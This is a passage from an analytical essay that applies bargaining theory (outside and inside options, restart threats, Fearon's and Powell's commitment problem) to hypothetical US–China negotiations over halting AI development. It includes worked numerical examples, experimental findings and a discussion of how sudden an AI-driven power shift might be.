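Now suppose either side can leave the talks for good and take an outside option. Economists often use outside options as the fallbacks in Nash's formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) considered this practice naive in *An outside option experiment*. They compared it with strategic play in a bargaining game and predicted that outside options would be irrelevant unless a bargainer would actually take one.

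If two equally patient sides, A and B, have 100 to divide, each can expect about 50 by staying and bargaining. If A could get 40 elsewhere, B could ignore a threat by A to leave unless it got 60, because A would do better by staying. If A could get 60 elsewhere, it would leave rather than accept 50, so B would have to offer 60 to keep it. B wouldn't have to offer more, since A would have nowhere better to go.

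An outside option therefore sets a floor under a side's share. If the two floors add up to more than 100, there is no deal. The next table compares this rule with the gap rule from Nash's theory, under which A's share depends on the difference between the two fallbacks.

| Change | A's share with the floor rule | A's share with the gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| A's outside option falls from 40 to 25 (B's is 20) | 50 → 50 | 60 → 52.5 |
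| A's outside option falls from 60 to 45 (B's is 20) | 60 → 50 | 70 → 62.5 |
| B's outside option rises from 30 to 55 (A's is 40) | 50 → 45 | 55 → 42.5 |

In the first row, A gives up 15 of its outside option but loses nothing in the deal, because it would never have left for 40. In the second row, A again gives up 15 but loses 10, because its outside option started at 60 and it can still get 50 by bargaining. It would lose less under the gap rule, so a leader that halts does not always do better under the floor rule. In the last row, A's outside option is unchanged, but B is now willing to leave for 55, so A has to settle for 45.

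These results depend on when a side can leave. Here it can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so its opponent always has one more chance to make an offer that persuades it to stay. Shaked also studied a game in which a side can leave straight after the other refuses its proposal, which lets it present that proposal as final. The other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so the theory no longer predicts a single outcome. A president's televised final offer may be closer to this second game than to face-to-face haggling.

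States that walk out of talks often come back, but the option to return may not affect the outcome. Muthoo (1995), in *On the Strategic Role of Outside Options in Bilateral Bargaining*, modeled talks that one player can leave to look for something better, and found the same outcome whether or not the rules allowed that player to return.

A more serious difficulty is that an outside option may itself depend on bargaining. If talks with China failed, for instance, the United States might try to restrict chips through an agreement with its allies, whose terms it would also have to negotiate. Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2025) studies a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one buyer values the good at 100 and the other at 60, the usual theory predicts a price close to 60 when everyone is patient. The paper shows that any price from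 50 to 100 is possible if the players' behaviour can depend on earlier rounds. In some of these equilibria, the sale is long delayed or goes to the buyer who values the good less.

Two added conditions restore the usual prediction. The seller must never approach a buyer hoping that the talks will fail, and a failed round with one buyer must not make a later sale to that same buyer much more likely. A government might violate the first condition by opening talks with a rival partly to show its allies that the rival was unreasonable.

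An outside option can even hurt the side that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a sale in which only the buyer knows how much she values the good. A buyer who values it little would like to prove this by delaying her response, but delay is harder when the seller can leave and sell on the open market. Buyers who value the good highly then become less willing to accept the seller's offer at once, and he ends up worse off. An American threat to walk out could similarly hurt the United States if it stopped China from using delay to show how little it would concede.

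### What each side gets while the talks continue

An inside option is the benefit a side gets while talks continue without agreement. *Inside Options* (Muthoo 2009) gives the example of a house seller who benefits from the house until she sells it. She doesn't have to leave the negotiations to get this benefit, so she loses less by refusing an offer.

To see how this changes the terms, let G_A and G_B be what each side would get if the talks went on for ever. A side that refuses an offer collects one period's worth of this, (1 − δ)G, before the next proposal. Call the total S, and let A's share be x when A proposes and y when B proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to be acceptable:

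S − x = (1 − δ)G_B + δ(S − y)

y = (1 − δ)G_A + δx

The solution is x = (S − G_B + δG_A)/(1 + δ). When the sides exchange offers quickly, this approaches (S + G_A − G_B)/2, which is the gap rule with inside options as the fallbacks. At an impatience rate of 10% a year, an inside option of 40 is a benefit of 4 a year for as long as the talks last.

Talks can also end without either side wanting them to, perhaps because of a military crisis, an AI accident or a change of government. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two alternating-offers games. In one the players want to agree because they are impatient, and in the other because the negotiations might break down. Both games lead to the Nash solution as these pressures become very small, but the fallbacks are what the players get during endless talks in the first game and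 what they get after a breakdown in the second. The value of choosing to leave does not belong in the formula in either game, although it can still act as a floor.

In practice, talks would involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, if neither side gets anything while talks continue, each side's fallback is λb/(λ + r), where b is its payoff after a breakdown, λ is the yearly rate of breakdown, and r is its rate of impatience. The table uses r = 0.1 for both sides and shows what A gets when a breakdown would leave A with 40 and the other side with 20, and after a halt has changed these payoffs to 25 and 35.

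| Yearly rate of breakdown (λ) | A's share before the halt | A's share after the halt | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 57.5 | 46.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 45.5 | 13.5 |

The halt doesn't affect A's terms if the talks are secure, but if they are fragile, A loses nearly the full 15 that the gap rule predicts. Relations between the United States and China suggest that the lower rows are more realistic.

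### Racing during the talks or only after them

American and Chinese companies are developing AI while their governments talk, so racing is currently an inside option for both. If A halted during the talks, each side's payoff from every further month without a deal would change, and the gap rule would apply.

If both governments had instead agreed not to race until the talks ended, either could race only by ending the talks, so racing would be an outside option. Suppose A then weakened its prospects in that later race, for example by letting its research teams disperse. This would worsen A's terms only if, before or after the change, one government expected more from racing than from the deal the two would reach if neither could leave the talks.

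The examples from the previous section give very different results depending on whether the fallbacks are treated as inside options or outside options. The next table shows both cases, using the fallbacks before and after A's halt.

| Example | Fallbacks (A, B) before → after | A's share, inside options | A's share, outside options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt lets B catch up (total 100) | (40, 20) → (25, 35) | 60 → 45 | 50 → 50 |
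| Race model of Roussel and colleagues (total 1) | (0.51, −0.26) → (0.76, 0.10) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.51 → 0.76 |
| RAND model (total 120) | (50, 50) → (30, 70) | 60 → 40 | 60 → 50 |

In Roussel and colleagues' model, A loses a little by halting if fallbacks count as inside options, as before, but gains a great deal if they count as outside options. Halting alone would give A 0.76, so B has to offer at least that much to get a treaty. B's own gain from the halt, 0.10, is too small to make B leave, so it doesn't affect the terms.

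The outside-option column assumes that both sides are equally patient, that endless talks are worth nothing to either, and that talks break down only when one side chooses to end them. The present talks don't meet these conditions, so the critics' gap rule is probably the better guide unless the two governments first agree on a standstill.

A leader could also halt only for the duration of the talks. B would benefit from A's restraint while they negotiated, but A could end the talks and resume racing. With inside options of 25 and 35, A would get 45. If racing were worth 40 to A, its threat to resume would have no effect, because A would do better by staying in the talks. If racing were worth 60, the threat would be credible and A would get 60. A temporary halt therefore poses the least risk to a leader's terms when the leader values winning the race very highly. A leader that fears the race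 is more likely to halt, but its threat to resume is weaker.

### Restarting as a threat

A could restart development without leaving the talks, much as governments have used weapons programmes as bargaining chips. The value of this threat depends on whether A can commit to carrying it out.

Nash's 1953 theory of variable threats covers the case with commitment. Each side must carry out its threat if the talks fail, as in the earlier example where A did best to announce that it would race. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, each picks the threat that moves the gap between their fallback payoffs furthest in its own favour, and every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

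On this theory, A's share depends on what it has bound itself to do if the talks fail, even if it has stopped racing in the meantime. Suppose a race would leave A with 40 and B with 20. If A can restart immediately and without loss, it still gets 60 out of 100 during its halt. If restarting takes time, and B catches up enough to change the race payoffs to 35 and 25, A gets 55.

But Binmore and colleagues point out in their survey that the theory makes sense only if the threats are real commitments, which are hard to make. A government could pass a law to end its halt on a fixed date unless B had signed by then, but B would know that the government could repeal it.

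Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, modelled a threat without commitment. A union and a firm negotiate a wage over a sequence of rounds, and the union decides whether to strike in each period without a contract. Fernandez and Glazer found equilibria in which the union strikes for several periods before the two sides agree, even though both are fully rational and fully informed and can foresee how a strike would end. They thought similar reasoning could help explain tariff wars, and wars in general.

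A leader that could restart a halted AI programme is in a similar position to the union. Take an invented example with 100 to divide and inside options of 25 for A and 35 for B while A's halt continues. If A raced, these would fall to 20 and 10. Racing, like a strike, would hurt both sides while it lasted, but it would hurt B more. If the two can exchange offers quickly, several outcomes are possible:

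- B expects A never to restart. A could gain nothing from racing for a while, because B would not change its demands, so A stays halted and gets 45.
- B expects A to race for a period each time B turns down one of its offers. A then gets 57.5. It would carry out the threat if it had to, because B would otherwise conclude that A would never restart, and A's share would fall to 45.
- A restarts development and neither side makes a serious offer for up to about two years, assuming that both discount the future at 10% a year. They then split the 100 roughly equally. A doesn't stop early because B would take this as weakness and hold it to 45, and B doesn't give in early because A would then hold out for 57.5.

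The last outcome is worse for both than signing immediately, when they could have had 50 each. A treaty signed after two years of racing has a present value at the start of only about 45 to A and 42.5 to B. This example leaves out the risk that the race ends in catastrophe before they sign.

*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) allows a wider range of choices during a disagreement, when the two sides play a game that determines their payoffs in each period. This model can also have more than one equilibrium, so the value of a reversible halt as a threat can't be worked out from the payoffs alone. It depends on what B expects A to do, and a government with a record of backing down would find it harder to reach the 57.5.

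### What happened in laboratory tests

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the outside option rule against the usual practice of putting outside options into Nash's formula. The two predictions differ most clearly when one person has an outside option worth less than an even split. The formula predicts that this person will get more than half, while the outside option rule predicts that the option won't affect the split. In their experiment, the outside option rule performed well by comparison.

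Other experiments have given the theory less support. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995) designed a game in which two players act at the same time. The first claims a share of a cake. The second either claims a share too or opts out, in which case she takes a fixed payment and the first player gets nothing. If both make claims, they split any leftover cake equally, but if the claims add up to more than the whole cake, both get nothing.

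Suppose the cake is worth 100 and the second player can opt out for a payment of 60. If the first player claims 35 and the second claims 60, they end up with 37.5 and 62.5, and both do better than if she had opted out. But if she fears that he will claim 50, she will take the safe 60, and the other 40 will be lost. The version published in 1998 reported that subjects often failed to reach efficient outcomes. In the halt talks, A runs this risk if it knows B has a good outside option and still tries to get as much as it can.

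*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Munighan, 1993) varied the discount factor, the outside options, the chance that the game would end after a refusal, and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the theory, and subjects often wasted some of the money. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between two versions of the game when the theory predicted a larger difference.

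*How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) provides the most useful numbers for judging a halt. Subjects bargained repeatedly against changing opponents. Each time, the experimenters randomly drew a new, unequal pair of fallbacks and told both players the fallbacks and the amount to be divided. Some subjects made simultaneous demands, and others bargained more freely.

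When their own or their opponent's fallback changed, subjects in both games responded only about half as much as the theory predicts. This weak response persisted with practice and with moderate changes in the amount of money at stake. Anbarci and Feltovich show that risk aversion can't explain it, but that a simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff can. If governments behaved the same way, A would lose about 7.5 of the 100 from a halt that changed the gap between the fallbacks by 30, instead of the predicted 15.

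They probably would not. The subjects in such experiments are usually students who play for small sums, and even if moderately higher stakes make no difference, national security might. Governments have advisers and months to prepare, and they must defend the result at home. They also have a history with each other, so a fairness norm that holds between strangers in a laboratory may be weaker between rivals. The norm might not disappear, since the Chinese pleas for allowances that the Los Angeles Times described are partly appeals to fairness.

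The experiments are better evidence about the theory's weaknesses. If people who know every payoff still waste money and react only weakly to each other's fallbacks, we have little reason to expect governments to follow the formulas exactly. Governments also have nobody to tell them what their fallbacks are worth, as Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects did. American and Chinese officials could disagree about whether a halt had weakened A at all, and B might then demand a concession that A saw no reason to make.

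## Fearon's commitment problem: why shifting power can defeat a bargain

Nash and Rubinstein assumed that both sides keep any agreement they sign. But governments can break treaties, and the temptation grows if one of them becomes much stronger after signing. James Fearon worked out when the prospect of such a shift would prevent a deal, and Robert Powell later derived a stricter test. Both wrote about war, but the argument applies to any step that a state might take, at a loss to itself, to avoid facing a stronger rival later, including sabotage of an AI project.

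### Why costly fighting is a puzzle

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that wars keep happening even though they are costly. In its example, two players have to divide $100. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In the terms used earlier, each player's fallback is $30 and the surplus is $40, the total that fighting would waste.

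The same reasoning works for other odds and costs. Suppose the stakes are worth 1, one side would win them with probability p, and fighting costs each side c. That side will accept any share above p − c, and its opponent will concede any share up to p + c. The gap between these limits is 2c, so a deal is possible whenever fighting costs something. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two sides didn't settle on roughly the result they expected from it and avoid the costs of fighting, not just that a state expected to gain.

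Fearon's result assumes that the stakes can be divided, and he allowed that an indivisible prize could in principle defeat a bargain. Powell disagreed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would be better off than if they fought. The hard part would be getting the loser to accept the result. Trump treated superintelligence as an indivisible prize when he remarked that whoever wins it wins everything. On Powell's argument, indivisibility alone would not rule out a deal.

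Fearon was left with two main explanations for war between rational states. One is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reason to exaggerate them. The other is the commitment problem, which could keep the baker from taking on her partner.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

Historians have often argued that a declining state may attack a rising one before it becomes too strong. A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. Fearon found this explanation incomplete. The rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it should be willing to offer the declining state concessions to hold off.

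The rising state can offer the declining state everything in dispute today. It can also promise generous terms for later, but once it is stronger it will do better by demanding more, and the declining state will do better by giving in than by fighting. Both states can foresee this, so the promise is not credible. If even conceding everything today would not make up for the worse terms to come, the declining state fights now.

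This can happen even when neither side is aggressive or mistaken about the other. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, though it may not expect an attack.

He illustrated this with the growth of Russian power before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that they would not push too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia could have broken that promise and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise would have been worthless. Fearon did not claim that this alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he thought fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk a war.

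In the AI case, A might propose to keep building AI and promise B a fair share of the benefits. If AI then made A much stronger, B would have no way to make A keep that promise. Conversely, if A halts while B continues, B may become the rising state, and A has to consider whether B would keep its promises.

### When the bargain fails

Let the stakes be worth 1 a year for ever. Let p1 be the rising state's power today, meaning the share of the stakes it could expect to win by force or coercion, and let p2 be its power from next year onwards. A fight settles the shares for good and costs each side c in every later year. The discount factor δ now covers a delay of one year. Suppose also that the rising state makes all the offers. The condition then follows in four steps:

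1. If the declining state fights now, it gets 1 − p1 − c every year, which is worth (1 − p1 − c)/(1 − δ) in total.
2. If it waits until next year, it could get only 1 − p2 − c a year by fighting. The rising state will offer it exactly that much and keep the rest.
3. The most the rising state can give it this year is everything, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(1 − p2 − c)/(1 − δ).
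4. The declining state fights if the total in step 1 is larger than the total in step 3. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms gives

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ).

Fearon's published condition has c(1 − δ)² on the right because each side in his model incurs the cost of war only once. A one-time cost of c is equivalent to a cost of c(1 − δ) every year, and substituting that amount for c gives his version. Powell noted a drawback of this assumption, which is that if the states are very patient, a one-time cost is negligible compared with benefits that last forever.

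With δ = 0.95, p1 = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the bargain fails once p2 exceeds about 0.53. Such a small shift can cause a fight because the rising state can give up only the first year's 1, while a stream of 1 a year is worth 20 in total at this discount factor. In every later year, the rising state takes all the savings from not fighting.

Suppose p2 is 0.6. The declining state gets 0.4 × 20 = 8 by fighting now and at most 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 by waiting, so it fights. The rising state also gets 8. Fighting wastes 4 of the 20, and an even split that both could rely on would have given them 10 each.

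The result depends on how long the stakes last. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) restates the problem for a game with only two periods. With the same numbers, its condition for a fight requires p2 to be above 1, which is impossible, so no shift in power would cause one. The first period contains about half of everything in dispute, so giving all of it to the declining state is more than enough to compensate it. The commitment problem is therefore most severe when the declining state expects its rival's advantage to last.

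### Powell's stricter condition

Powell's condition shows when a bargain fails however favourable the later terms are to the declining state. Suppose the declining state makes all the offers. After the shift it has to leave the rising state only what that state could get by fighting, which is p2 − c_rising a year. The declining state keeps 1 − p2 + c_rising, so waiting is now worth up to 1 + δ(1 − p2 + c_rising)/(1 − δ). It fights now if

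δp2 − p1 > c_declining + δc_rising.

If this holds, no division of the later gains can make the bargain acceptable to both states. The declining state would need more than the rising state would ever leave it, since the rising state can always fight for a larger share. Powell stated more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from agreement. He found the same mechanism in other scholars' models of coups, civil wars and democratic transitions.

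With the same numbers as before, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.095 = 0.195, and the bargain fails once p2 exceeds about 0.73. If p2 is 0.6, the declining state can now get 10.5 by waiting, compared with 8 by fighting, so the bargain holds. If p2 is 0.9, it can get only 4.8 by waiting, so the bargain fails.

The two thresholds differ because they are based on different assumptions about who holds the bargaining power after the shift. The gap between them is 0.2, exactly the total that the two sides save each year by not fighting.

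| Who keeps the yearly savings after the shift | Bargain fails if p2 is above |
|---|---|
| Rising state keeps all of them | 0.53 |
| The two sides split them equally | 0.63 |
| Declining state keeps all of them | 0.73 |

The gap rule from Nash's theory corresponds to the middle row. If the two sides are equally patient, the floor rule for outside options corresponds to the last row. Under that rule, if a rising state could get more than half by fighting, even after subtracting its losses from fighting, the other side would offer it exactly that net amount.

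The first row applies to a rising state strong enough to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Fearon noted that in this case the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state would have to offer more, and the declining state would have less reason to fight now. An AI-enabled lead large enough to worry a rival might also let the leading state dictate terms, so the 0.73 may be too reassuring.

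### Why speed matters

Suppose the rising state's power grows from 0.5 to 0.9. If this happens in a single year, δp2 − p1 is 0.855 − 0.5 = 0.355, well above the 0.195 in Powell's condition, and the bargain fails. If the same rise happens in ten yearly steps of 0.04, the difference is only 0.013 in the first year and lower in each year after that. Every step stays below 0.195 because the other state's loss is small enough for the rising state to make up for it by conceding that year's stakes.

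But checking one year at a time can miss the danger of a slow shift in power. Krainin (2015) found that a relatively slow but persistent shift can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. A declining state that looks ahead will care about where the shift ends. The next table keeps the assumptions most favourable to peace. The declining state gets everything during the rise and 0.2 a year afterwards.

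| Years the rise of 0.4 takes | Most the declining state can get by waiting | What it gets by fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 8 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 8 |

The bargain holds if the rise takes six years or more. If it takes five, the declining state fights at the start, even though each yearly shift in power of 0.08 would pass Powell's test.

The cut-off depends heavily on patience. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the rise has to take at least 29 years for the bargain to hold. Patient states are harder to satisfy here because they give more weight to the long period of weakness that follows a few good years, whereas in Rubinstein's game patience gets a side better terms. A government that thinks mainly about the next election might accept a deal that a more far-sighted one would refuse.

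A slow rise gives less protection if the rising state makes all the offers. In that case the first step of 0.04 already breaches the condition, because 0.013 is more than 0.005. The rise would have to be spread over at least thirteen years to meet the condition.

### Could an AI leader promise restraint?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study what the United States could do to lower that risk. They focus on a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. They doubt that AI will make this possible, but a rival that believes it will could still be tempted to act first.

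Patell and Guest explain why a rival might doubt a US promise not to use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. The promise has to hold when the United States is far more powerful, and penalties that look large now may look trivial then. An aggressive government could act with restraint until it had the advantage and then break the promise. Voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain. Even a sincere government could change its mind, or lose office to one with different aims.

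In the model, if power shifts from 0.5 to 0.9 in a year, the declining state needs about 0.37 of the stakes a year afterwards to make waiting worthwhile. Without a binding promise, the rising state would leave it between 0 and 0.2, depending on who held the bargaining power. The penalty for breaking the promise would therefore have to be roughly 17% to 37% of the entire stakes every year. Damage to a country's reputation might be a much smaller penalty.

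Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they allow for uncertainty. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse it. Suppose the rival thinks the rising state's power will either jump to 0.9 next year or stay at 0.5 for good. If the rival expects to hold the bargaining power in either case, it will wait if it puts the chance of the jump below about 58%. If it expects the rising state to hold the bargaining power, that threshold drops to about 8%. When the rival's estimate is slightly above the threshold, a modest reassurance could persuade it to wait.

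Rivals may also expect the advantage to be temporary, perhaps because they think they will catch up. Patell and Guest point out that American restraint would then have to last only until the situation changed. That expectation would make today's concessions worth more relative to later losses, as in Chadefaux's two-period game.

### Concessions and first strikes

The bargain itself can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to help defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to demand more. The refusal may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Advanced chips raise a similar problem in talks between A and B, since they would help B build the systems that A fears.

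In later work, which Powell discusses, Fearon found that such concessions need not lead to war. If each concession changes the military balance only slightly, one side gives ground step by step and the two never fight. War becomes a danger when a single concession causes a large jump in power. Powell calculated that if fighting destroys a fraction d of the stakes, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to ensure a fight, or 0.25 if fighting destroys a fifth of the stakes. This suggests that A could more safely license chips to B in small batches than hand over enough at once for B to catch up.

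Powell traced the danger of first strikes to the same mechanism. A state that keeps talking when it could attack gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is stable if a state's chance of winning is higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. With costs of 0.1 each, the difference must exceed 0.2. A cyberattack that could disable a rival's data centres before it could respond might have an effect this large. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, and thought they mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

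### What the argument assumes

Both models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell showed how a deal can fail when the people in power have their own interests. Suppose two states dispute stakes worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war destroys 10% of the stakes. Each state can expect 45 from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gives each between 45 and 55.

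Now suppose a faction in one state gets 80% of that state's share if it stays in office and 20% if it loses office. It has a 50% chance of staying in office if it settles and an 80% chance if it fights and wins. Fighting is then worth 30.6 to the faction, so its state would have to get at least 61.2 in a settlement for the faction to do as well. The other state will concede no more than 55, so there is no deal. A president who expected to lose office for signing a halt treaty might refuse one that was good for the country.

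Domestic politics can also restrain a state from acting. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, whereas leaders of declining authoritarian states had preferred to. Many scholars regard the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a counterexample.

The models also assume complete information, so both sides know p1, p2 and each other's costs. Powell made this assumption deliberately, because he thought uncertainty explained some wars poorly. Britain, for example, became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. But nobody knows how much power advanced AI would confer. Doubt about a shift can help keep the peace, as the 58% and 8% thresholds show, but a declining state that overestimates the shift may act when it has no need to.

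Fearon also assumes that no outside authority can enforce the deal. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could pressure a smaller country, but it would have more trouble pressuring the United States or China, which would lead it.

These models also assume that fighting settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticised the theory for not explaining how fighting would resolve the commitment problem unless it destroyed one side. Sabotage of an AI project might set it back by only a year or two, after which the declining state would face the same choice again. Action that only delays the project is worth less than the models suggest, so the thresholds for p2 would be higher.

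The models also leave out the expense of keeping the peace, apart from what each side concedes. Powell thought this unrealistic, because a state may have to spend heavily on its forces every year to deter an attack. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state that could deter its rival indefinitely might still attack in the hope of ending the expense. An open-ended AI race could tempt states to attack for the same reason.

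Critics have objected most to the assumption that states bargain only over the stakes and cannot negotiate over power itself. Chadefaux called it "implausible", since states often do negotiate over weapons and troop positions. Fearon had also noted that a rising state might limit its own strength to avoid an attack. The assumption is easier to defend if power shifts because one economy grows faster than another, which a government can't easily stop. But Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that the shifts large and fast enough to risk war usually come from decisions, such as building a new weapon. Training a more powerful AI system is also a decision, and a halt treaty would be a bargain over whether to train one.

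## How large and how sudden an AI power shift could be

The commitment problem depends on how much power the rising state gains and how quickly. In the running example, a bargain may survive a small or gradual shift, but it fails if one side's power jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 within a year. Researchers disagree about which kind of shift AI would bring. Some expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate all the others, while Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would prevent this.

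### The case for a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence in place. With a "strategic monopoly", it would overturn the nuclear balance and have its rivals at its mercy. Superintelligence could lead to a monopoly because it would speed up all military research, giving its owner a series of new weapons. They compare the possible mismatch to the one between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs.

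They think some leaders facing such a prospect might turn to preventive action, and they give two precedents. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the precedents are stronger evidence that preventive attacks are tempting than that leaders carry them out.

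Katzke and Futerman write that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. The advantage is also relative, so the leader might never get it if AI spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why retaliation matters so much. Suppose a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy with probability π. Success is worth V, failure brings retaliation that costs D, and the attacker pays I in either case. Attacking is worthwhile only if

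V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With D = 100 and I = 1, the prize must be worth more than about 12 to justify a strike that is 90% likely to succeed, 102 if it is 50% likely, and 910 if it is 10% likely. A state that can probably retaliate is therefore safe from attack except by a rival with the most extreme motives. The paper argues that the AGI race has no such safeguard, because the loser could not strike back and waiting would not make a state safer. But this follows from its assumption that whoever gets AGI first will dominate the other side in every domain, which the critics reject.

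In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney estimates that a country which alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks rivals would object less to the superintelligence itself than to losing any way to hold its owner to a promise. If the owner could guarantee to share the resulting wealth, rivals would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. He also expects each side to know little about the other's progress. Satellites can show roughly how big a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs, and spies may be the only good source of information once companies stop releasing their best models.

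One reader of the essay had looked into the same question and put the chance below 10%, mainly because it is so hard to reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that developed too gradually to alarm anyone. These are all informal judgements, and the two probabilities differ enough to change the model's prediction.

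### Rapid progress and relative power

Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Progress at that speed doesn't necessarily change the balance between two states. If B is six months behind A and both advance at this rate, A's algorithms will stay about 1.7 times as efficient as B's.

The gap would widen if A's AI systems took over much of the work of AI research. Suppose this made A's progress ten times as fast while B continued at the old pace. Within six months, A's lead would grow from half a year of ordinary progress to five years, and its algorithms would be 3^5, or 243, times as efficient as B's. Researchers call this kind of feedback loop an intelligence explosion, and it is the best reason to expect a sudden shift.

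*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages may already be visible, since AI coding agents now do crucial work in AI engineering. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Since the survey, forecasts of when AI will outperform humans this broadly have quickly moved earlier.

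Specialists still disagree widely about the timing of AGI. The forecasts in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, cover most of the range. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps thought it was 15 to 30 years away.

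Even a very large lead in AI doesn't by itself give a state coercive power. In the commitment model, p2 is what a state could take by force or threats, and algorithms 243 times as efficient may still be unable to find a submarine. A state has to turn its lead into weapons or industrial output that threatens something its opponent can't protect. The opponent may also steal the technology, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. They add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore assess the same AI systems and each expect to win a war.

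### Fearon's case for the nuclear stalemate

Fearon argues in his chapter of the RAND volume that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He uses "AGI" loosely, to cover everything from existing AI to superintelligence. He thinks nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it is quite secure from invasion, and the much larger American arsenal has not noticeably helped the United States make it abandon its weapons programme. By this reasoning, enormous economic growth from AI would not enable one nuclear power to conquer another.

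AGI could change this by making possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

Suppose the target has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys them all only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time if the chance for each launcher is 99.9%. In the first-strike formula above, the prize would have to be worth about 176 in the first case and about 12 in the second. An attacker that could not test the operation would have trouble telling which case it was in, even with excellent simulations. The chances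 might not be independent, though, because one undiscovered flaw in the target's communications could disable many weapons at once.

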